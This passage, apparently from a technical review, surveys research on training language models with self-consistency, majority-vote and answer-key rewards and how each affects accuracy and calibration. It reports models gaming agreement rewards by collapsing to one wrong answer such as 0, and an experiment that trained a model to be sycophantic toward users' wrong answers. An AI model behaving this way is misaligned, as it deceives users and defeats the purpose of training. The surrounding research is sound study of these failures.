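A poll of 200 votes picks the right answer at least 98% of the time when each vote has a 60% chance of being right, and the wrong answer at least 98% of the time when that chance is 40%. A large poll therefore reduces the effect of chance, but it also makes the wrong answer almost certain to win when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

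Experiments with mathematical reasoning show a similar early gain. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models rewarded for self-consistency at first did about as well as models trained on the true answers. Later they optimised consistency at the expense of correctness, which can lead to collapse, according to the paper. One proposed remedy is to stop training early.

The illustration treats each question separately, but all of a real model's answers depend on the same parameters, so training on one question can change the majority answer to another, for better or worse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* uses this to explain why majority-vote rewards can have similar effects to verified ones. It examines whether the errors in the votes share a component across a batch of questions. If they don't, wrong votes may push the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancel out.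 According to the paper, however, it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

A wrong majority can also make the right answer too rare to recover. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how this develops during training. In the illustration, the right answer's share falls from 0.3 to 0.03 after three rounds, and the chance that it is missing from a sample of eight answers rises from 6% to 79%. If a developer then switched to rewarding correct answers, most samples would contain none to reward.

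### Rewarding the same answer across rewordings

A reward for agreement across wordings is harder to earn, because a model can give the same answer every time under one wording and a different answer under another. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced ParaRel, tried training for this kind of consistency. It trained a model further with a penalty for making different predictions under two wordings of the same fact. To preserve the model's other abilities, it applied the penalty only to a set of candidate answers and kept training the model on its original task of filling in missing words. The penalty doesn't depend on which candidate is right, so a model can avoid it by naming the same wrong capital city under both wordings.

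*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B rewords each problem, and the model being trained writes eight solutions to each version. The majority answer to each version becomes the label for solutions to the other.

Crossing the labels matters most when the two wordings produce different answers. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time under the first wording and B 60% of the time under the second. An ordinary majority vote would reward A for the first and B for the second, reinforcing the inconsistency. Crossed labels reward B for the first and A for the second, so neither answer gains a lasting advantage under either wording, and confidence needn't rise. When the wordings agree, crossed labels have the same effect as an ordinary vote, including when both majorities are wrong.

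Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on competition problems (MATH500) and simpler school problems (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of each set it solved.

| Training labels | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.4 | 27.8 |
| Majority vote, original wording | 79.8 | 89.8 |
| Majority vote, both wordings | 80.2 | 93.5 |
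| Crossed majority votes | 81.2 | 93.7 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 |

Crossing the labels added 1.0 and 0.2 points to the gains from ordinary votes on the same two sets of problems. Much of the GSM8K gain probably has little to do with mathematics. A model that can solve 72% of competition problems should solve more than 28% of school problems, so the untrained model may have had trouble giving its answers in the expected form.

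Ordinary majority voting eventually collapsed in these experiments, with the accuracy of the majority labels falling almost to zero. In one example, the trained model correctly simplified a fraction to 109/33, added the two numbers to get 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. If agreement among such a model's answers were used as its confidence, the model would be close to certain while getting nearly everything wrong.

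Rewording doesn't rule out this failure, since answering 0 under every wording also earns the full reward. Training with crossed labels was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH problems may allow more varied rewordings. A second version of their method, which takes its labels from a copy of the model that changes slowly during training, was stable on both datasets. After training on DAPO-14k, the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base solved 64.1% of GSM8K problems with ordinary voting, 75.9% with crossed labels and 91.9% with labels from the slower copy. These results cover accuracy and stability, but not the models' calibration on the problems they still got wrong.

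Systems that look up documents before answering have an additional source of inconsistency. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) found that different wordings of a question often retrieved different documents, so a model's answers may change because it has read different material. The paper trains a model on six rewordings of each question, with four answers to each, and rewards an answer for being similar to answers given under other wordings. To save computation, it compares each answer with one answer from each of three other wordings instead of with all of them. Accuracy changed little on average across the test settings, which suggests that a system can be noticeably inconsistent without being less accurate overall.

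### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency much more widely. Standard training scores each response separately, but some failures appear only when responses are compared. If a model agrees with whatever opinion a user expresses, for example, each reply may look reasonable until a user with the opposite opinion gets the opposite answer. A single response also can't show whether a model changes its answer when a question is reworded.

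They propose a general consistency score that compares a group of related inputs and outputs. For rewordings, the score is 0 if two equivalent questions get equivalent answers and −1 if they don't. Training would then maximise

standard objective + λ × average consistency score,

where λ sets the importance of consistency. A language model could act as the judge, because it is often easier to check whether two answers agree than to write a good one. The same framework covers consistency between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour.

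Calibration fits into the framework only if someone supplies the true answers. The model states its probability of answering a question correctly and then answers the question several times. A proper scoring rule compares the stated probability with the share of right answers. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't compute that share without the true answers. They cite RLCR, which two of them, Damani and Puri, helped develop, as an example of this approach.

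Pres and colleagues also recognise that a model could score well on consistency in a useless way, such as by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore recommend against training for consistency alone. They suggest combining it with a standard objective that rewards good responses, and also suggest limiting how far the model can drift from its original state.

Either suggestion would help in the illustration above. If each answer earns 1 for being right plus λ times its share of the votes, a right answer with a share of 0.3 earns 1 + 0.3λ, and a wrong answer with a share of 0.5 earns 0.5λ. The right answer earns more as long as λ is below 5. This requires an answer key for the training questions, but limiting drift doesn't. If the penalty always measures distance from the original model instead of from the previous round's, agreement stops at 73% instead of 95%. That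 still leaves the model 13 points overconfident, and without graded answers a developer wouldn't know how strong to make the penalty.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself is better suited to removing unwanted variation than to teaching it to recognise what it doesn't know, because consistency can't determine which of two conflicting responses should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains a model's descriptions of its behaviour to match what it does, gives an example in which a model's stated rule conflicts with its response to a request. Training can resolve the conflict by teaching the model to refuse the request or by relaxing the rule, and both outcomes count as consistent.

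An answer key can also change which kind of agreement earns a reward. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, reward right answers for agreeing with a model's other answers and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. Their method, CSR, samples eight answers to a single wording of each question. If a is the share of the other seven answers that agree with a given answer, the rewards are

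right answer: 1 + λa

wrong answer: λ(1 − a).

Suppose two of the eight answers are right, five repeat the same mistake, and one makes a different mistake. With λ at 0.8, its value early in training, each right answer gets a reward of 1.11, each repeated mistake 0.34, and the isolated mistake 0.80. A majority-vote reward would give 1 to each of the five repeated mistakes and 0 to the right answers. CSR can therefore train against consistent errors, which training on agreement alone would reinforce.

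Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, without giving them the supporting paragraphs. They then measured each model's confidence from the semantic entropy of 16 sampled answers. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and three datasets not used in training.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Rewarded only for right answers | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
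| Llama | Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Llama | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | Calibration error | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Qwen | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | Calibration error | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| Mistral | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

CSR also raised AUROC, so it did more than shift the general level of confidence. RLCR also reduced the average calibration error of all three models in this comparison, but it lowered their AUROC. The comparison is not entirely even, because Yu and colleagues scored RLCR on a single answer with a stated confidence, while CSR drew on 16 answers.

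The tradeoff with CSR was a smaller gain in accuracy. On HotpotQA, Llama answered 18.8% of questions correctly before training, 27.0% after training with CSR, and 30.8% after training that rewarded only right answers. The CSR reward may partly explain this difference, because λ has risen to 1.2 by the end of training, and in the example above the isolated mistake then earns 1.20 while each right answer earns 1.17. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama with the agreement part of the reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples, even though its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.99.

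## What do repeated rounds of self-training do to calibration?

Each round of repeated self-training starts from the model or the answers that the previous round produced, so overconfidence could build up, and in some experiments it does. But after the same number of rounds, models can be far better or far worse calibrated depending on what they were trained on, and several rounds of plain self-training can leave confidence almost unchanged.

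### Revising the same answer

In one kind of self-improvement, the model revises its answers without being retrained between rounds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over repeated rounds of this on MMLU, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. In each round, the model comments on its last answer and then rewrites it. They tested plain prompts, prompts that ask for written reasoning first, and models fine-tuned once on examples of self-correction.

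Calibration error rose as the rounds went on. By the fifth round, the DeepSeek model's most confident answers were less accurate than in the first. Llama 2 also became more overconfident, but with plain prompts its accuracy fell from round to round, which raises calibration error even if confidence stays the same.

The trend is hard to interpret because the calibration errors were very large. Llama 2's error reached at most 0.7, and the DeepSeek model's was higher than Llama 2's. Overconfidence can produce an error of 0.7 only if accuracy is 30% or lower, and guessing among MMLU's four options would get 25%.

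Huang and colleagues then added a calibration step, in which a small network picks a temperature for rescaling the model's probabilities. Calibrating once after all the rounds gave the lowest error. Calibrating once before the rounds worked badly, and left Llama 2 with a much higher error than self-improvement alone. This may be because a correction that suits the first answers doesn't always suit the revised ones.

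Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that calibrating in every round works best, but their results and conclusion favour a single calibration at the end. They suggest that the revisions dilute the effect of calibration. But each round ends with a calibration step, so it's unclear why the last one doesn't correct the error.

### Learning only from correct solutions

Other loops retrain the model in every round. In a widely used method called STaR, the model writes solutions to a set of problems, a program keeps those with the right final answer, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them before the next round. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EpiCaR* that this causes overconfidence because the model never sees a wrong solution labelled as wrong. If it solves a problem in four attempts out of ten, STaR trains it on those four and discards the other six, so the training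 data doesn't show that the model usually fails.

EpiCaR keeps the failures. Each of its three rounds has four steps.

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset.
2. A program checks them against the answer key.
3. A correct solution becomes two training examples, one that teaches the solution and one that asks whether it is correct, with the reply "yes". A wrong solution becomes only an example of the second kind, with the reply "no".
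4. The developer shuffles the examples and fine-tunes the model on them.

The model's confidence in a solution is then

confidence = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)).

The program also makes the model put its final answer in the required format, so that a correct solution doesn't get a "no" because of its layout.

The table shows results on MATH. Each cell gives the figures for the untrained model, STaR and EpiCaR, in that order.

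| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3 / 3.5 / 3.3 | 0.841 / 0.838 / 0.871 | 0.525 / 0.491 / 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 / 7.4 / 8.6 | 0.376 / 0.382 / 0.108 | 0.555 / 0.562 / 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 / 13.5 / 14.4 | 0.496 / 0.494 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.570 / 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 / 38.2 / 42.3 | 0.101 / 0.124 / 0.297 | 0.408 / 0.430 / 0.637 |
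| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 / 43.2 / 43.5 | 0.093 / 0.273 / 0.137 | 0.676 / 0.765 / 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 / 49.5 / 49.8 | 0.196 / 0.179 / 0.131 | 0.727 / 0.710 / 0.797 |

STaR damaged calibration less than the argument implies. It changed the calibration error by less than 0.03 in five of the six models, and only Qwen-3-4B became much worse calibrated. It also raised AUROC in four of the six.

EpiCaR had the highest AUROC for every model, so its "no" examples seem to help a model recognise its failed solutions. Compared with the untrained models, calibration error fell in three cases and rose in three. For Qwen-3-1.7B, rescaling with a single temperature reduced the error from 0.297 to 0.079.

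Llama-3-3B had the largest drop in calibration error, from 0.376 to 0.108, but this is weak evidence of better calibration because the trained model solves only 8.6% of the problems. If it had given every solution a confidence of zero, its calibration error and Brier score would both have been 0.086, better than the 0.108 and 0.097 it achieved. The result for Qwen-3-8B is stronger evidence because that model solves about half of the problems. Its Brier score improved from 0.259 to 0.206, whereas a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

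On the easier problems of GSM8K, which the models had not trained on, EpiCaR raised Qwen-3-8B's calibration error from 0.215 to 0.364. The model got 89.5% of these problems right, so even if it had been certain of every answer, its error would have been only 0.105. At least 0.26 of the error must therefore come from underconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proposes positive calibration error, which would show this because it counts only the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy.

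Yeom and colleagues suggest that their training teaches a model to rank its solutions without teaching it to give accurate probabilities. But fine-tuning on "yes" and "no" labels uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so it should teach accurate probabilities on problems like those in the training set. The change in difficulty is a likelier explanation. On MATH, the model learned to expect failure about half the time, and it presumably carried that expectation over to easier problems.

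### Majority votes in place of an answer key

Both STaR and EpiCaR need an answer key in every round. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with a majority vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and reinforcement learning rewards the responses that match the most common answer. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

Accuracy rose sharply in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Across the six models in the main experiment, the average gain was 24.4 percentage points on MATH-500 but only 2.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA probably depends more on whether a model knows particular facts, so it better shows how much voting can help with unknown unknowns.

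Some of the gain in mathematics may come from learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved a smaller share of the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than of those of middle difficulty (36.3%). Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (pieces of words), not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, its responses to these problems averaged 624 tokens, and it solved 71.2% of them.

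Training can also make a model more accurate than its original majority vote. On another set of competition problems, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 percentage points higher than the original model's majority answers. Practice on one problem had presumably improved the majority answers to others, an effect that the worked example in the discussion of KnowRL left out.

Zuo and colleagues explain why wrong labels do so little harm. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME, its majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Its wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer even when that was wrong too, so they correctly received a reward of 0. But it matters for calibration that, on the 63% of problems where the majority answer was wrong, every rewarded response was wrong, so training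 made a wrong answer more common.

Zuo and colleagues measure accuracy, not calibration, but their AIME figures allow a rough estimate. The original model's most common answer made up 16.6% of its responses on average and was right 37% of the time. If we treat that share as the model's confidence, the model was about 20 points underconfident. After training, about 40% of responses were right, so the most common answer must have made up at least that share. The most common answer was rarely right on more than half of the problems during training, so the model would become overconfident once the share passed about 50%.

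Later papers try to make the vote more reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with an outside tool. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on how all the answers are distributed instead of on a single winning answer. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) gives each response a graded reward based on how well it fits with the others. It raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Direct measurements of calibration error under a majority-vote reward are hard to find.

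### Supplying the correct answers

A loop could instead find questions that the model can't answer and train it on the correct answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a single round of this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sorted the facts into four categories:

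- HighlyKnown facts, which the model gets right with every set of examples.
- MaybeKnown facts, which it gets right with some sets but not others.
- WeaklyKnown facts, which it gets right only in some random samples.
- Unknown facts, which it never gets right.

They then fine-tuned the model on one category at a time, using the same number of facts each time. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through the data, by which time it had memorised every training fact.

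| Training facts | Stopped early | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |

Memorising unknown facts damaged what the model already knew. On HighlyKnown test facts, the model trained on Unknown facts was right 95.6% of the time when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. For training sets that mix known and unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues fitted the formula

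accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts).

If half of the facts are unknown, learning all of the known ones adds about 3.7 points, and learning all of the unknown ones takes away about 4.2. The model learns unknown facts more slowly, so stopping early avoids most of the harm, but the model then learns few of those facts.

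The MaybeKnown facts, which gave the best results, most closely resemble questions a model answers inconsistently, but inconsistency alone can't identify them. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes answered Belmopan and sometimes the correct answer, Punta Gorda. Asked where Benedict is located, it named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. A loop that selects questions the model answers inconsistently would include both, mixing the most useful training facts with the most harmful. A developer with an answer key could avoid this by keeping only the questions the model sometimes gets right.

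Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" in a training set of half known and half unknown facts. The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both when training stopped early and after 50 passes. But it answered only 58.7% of the questions when training stopped early and 55.6% after 50 passes. It therefore answered 36.3% and 34.4% of all questions correctly, compared with 43.0% and 38.8% when it trained on the real answers.

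### Why new facts damage old ones

The model's accuracy also fell on kinds of facts that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a different cause. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were learning such a habit, both kinds of name should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes.

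Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar stored ones. In their simplified model, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to

learning rate × effect on the answer "Greece" × overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan.

The overlap is large for names that resemble real cities and small for codes. Names that mixed parts of city names with parts of codes did an intermediate amount of damage.

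This suggests two remedies. One is self-distillation, which adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Self-distillation reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. The other is to train only the attention layers, which pass information between words. This protected old facts about as well, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. It would suit a loop that teaches a model how to respond, for example with "I don't know", but not one that supplies missing answers.

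Other researchers change the training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds a small number of known facts late in training, which reduces hallucination. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of matching the data to what the model already knows. Mixing in old facts may not be enough by itself, because *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that it only partly prevents the damage.

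These experiments mostly measure accuracy, so they don't settle what happens to confidence. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model had known, but a habit of guessing could still affect questions it could never answer. *How do language models learn facts?*, however, reports that as soon as a model starts to acquire facts about some individuals, it also becomes overconfident in wrong predictions about others. In a repeated loop, each round's new facts could also displace old ones, which the next round would have to find and reteach.

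### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

A short test found that training on a faulty reward had little effect on calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users even when they are wrong. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and lost 1 for contradicting it, with up to half a point extra for words that express certainty.

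On 1,000 MMLU questions, calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct trivia answers, and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. These differences are well within chance (p = 0.38 for the sycophantic model against the original), so the experiment did not show the "collapse" in the title. Sahoo points out that the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training. The test may also have missed the effect, because the training rewarded written replies to a user with a wrong opinion, whereas the test measured the model's probabilities for four options with no opinion in the prompt.

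Sahoo then recalibrated all three models on 200 graded questions. The error fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for the one with ordinary fine-tuning. Sahoo attributes the remaining gap to the reward, but the original model, which was trained without that reward, still had an error of 0.060.

### Repetition and the training target

Training can make a model overconfident even without repeated rounds. The chat models in the SupportCal experiments were overconfident, and *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) shows the same effect in several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Overconfidence after repeated rounds is therefore weak evidence that the repetition caused it.

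In theory, repeated self-training could raise a model's confidence even if the training target favours no answer. Suppose a model gives one answer with a probability of 0.6 and another with 0.4, then trains on its own unfiltered answers. With thousands of samples, about 60% of the training examples contain the first answer, so the probabilities barely change. With ten samples, the split might be seven to three or five to five, and a model that fits it exactly starts the next round with those probabilities. With ten samples per round, the chance that two answers sampled from the model differ shrinks by a tenth each round on average, from 48% to about 28% after five rounds, while the model's expected accuracy stays the same.

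*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) suggests that this drift can be small in practice. It fits a temperature correction to the original model and checks whether the same correction still works after five rounds. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on its own output in the standard way, the error was 0.090 with the old correction and 0.089 with one refitted on graded answers. When reference data (presumably answers from outside the loop) made up half of the training set, the errors were 0.192 and 0.078, respectively. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference data, they were 0.247 and 0.059.

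Adding outside data to the self-training loop, which is meant to keep the model from degrading, changed the level of confidence much more than self-training did. The change was easy to correct. In all three cases, a temperature that the researchers chose without graded answers, by matching the entropy of the model's predictions, worked about as well as a refitted temperature. These results don't show whether the models became better or worse at recognising particular errors.

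The EpiCaR experiment also suggests that the training target affects calibration more than repetition does. STaR and EpiCaR both ran for three rounds, but their calibration errors differed by 0.27 for Llama-3-3B and, with the ranking reversed, by 0.17 for Qwen-3-1.7B.

Repeated rounds may matter more when each round selects questions the model answers inconsistently, because the selection changes as the model changes. Suppose a model gives three different wrong answers to a question, and a round of majority-vote training makes it settle on one of them. The next round would leave that question out of the training data, even though the model had become sure of a wrong answer.

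A direct test of repetition would keep the target and the amount of training fixed and vary only the number of rounds. For example, one model could train on 6,000 examples in a single round and another on 2,000 in each of three rounds, with new answers and a new selection of questions each time. Measuring accuracy, calibration error and AUROC on the same graded questions after every round would show how much of any change comes from repetition.
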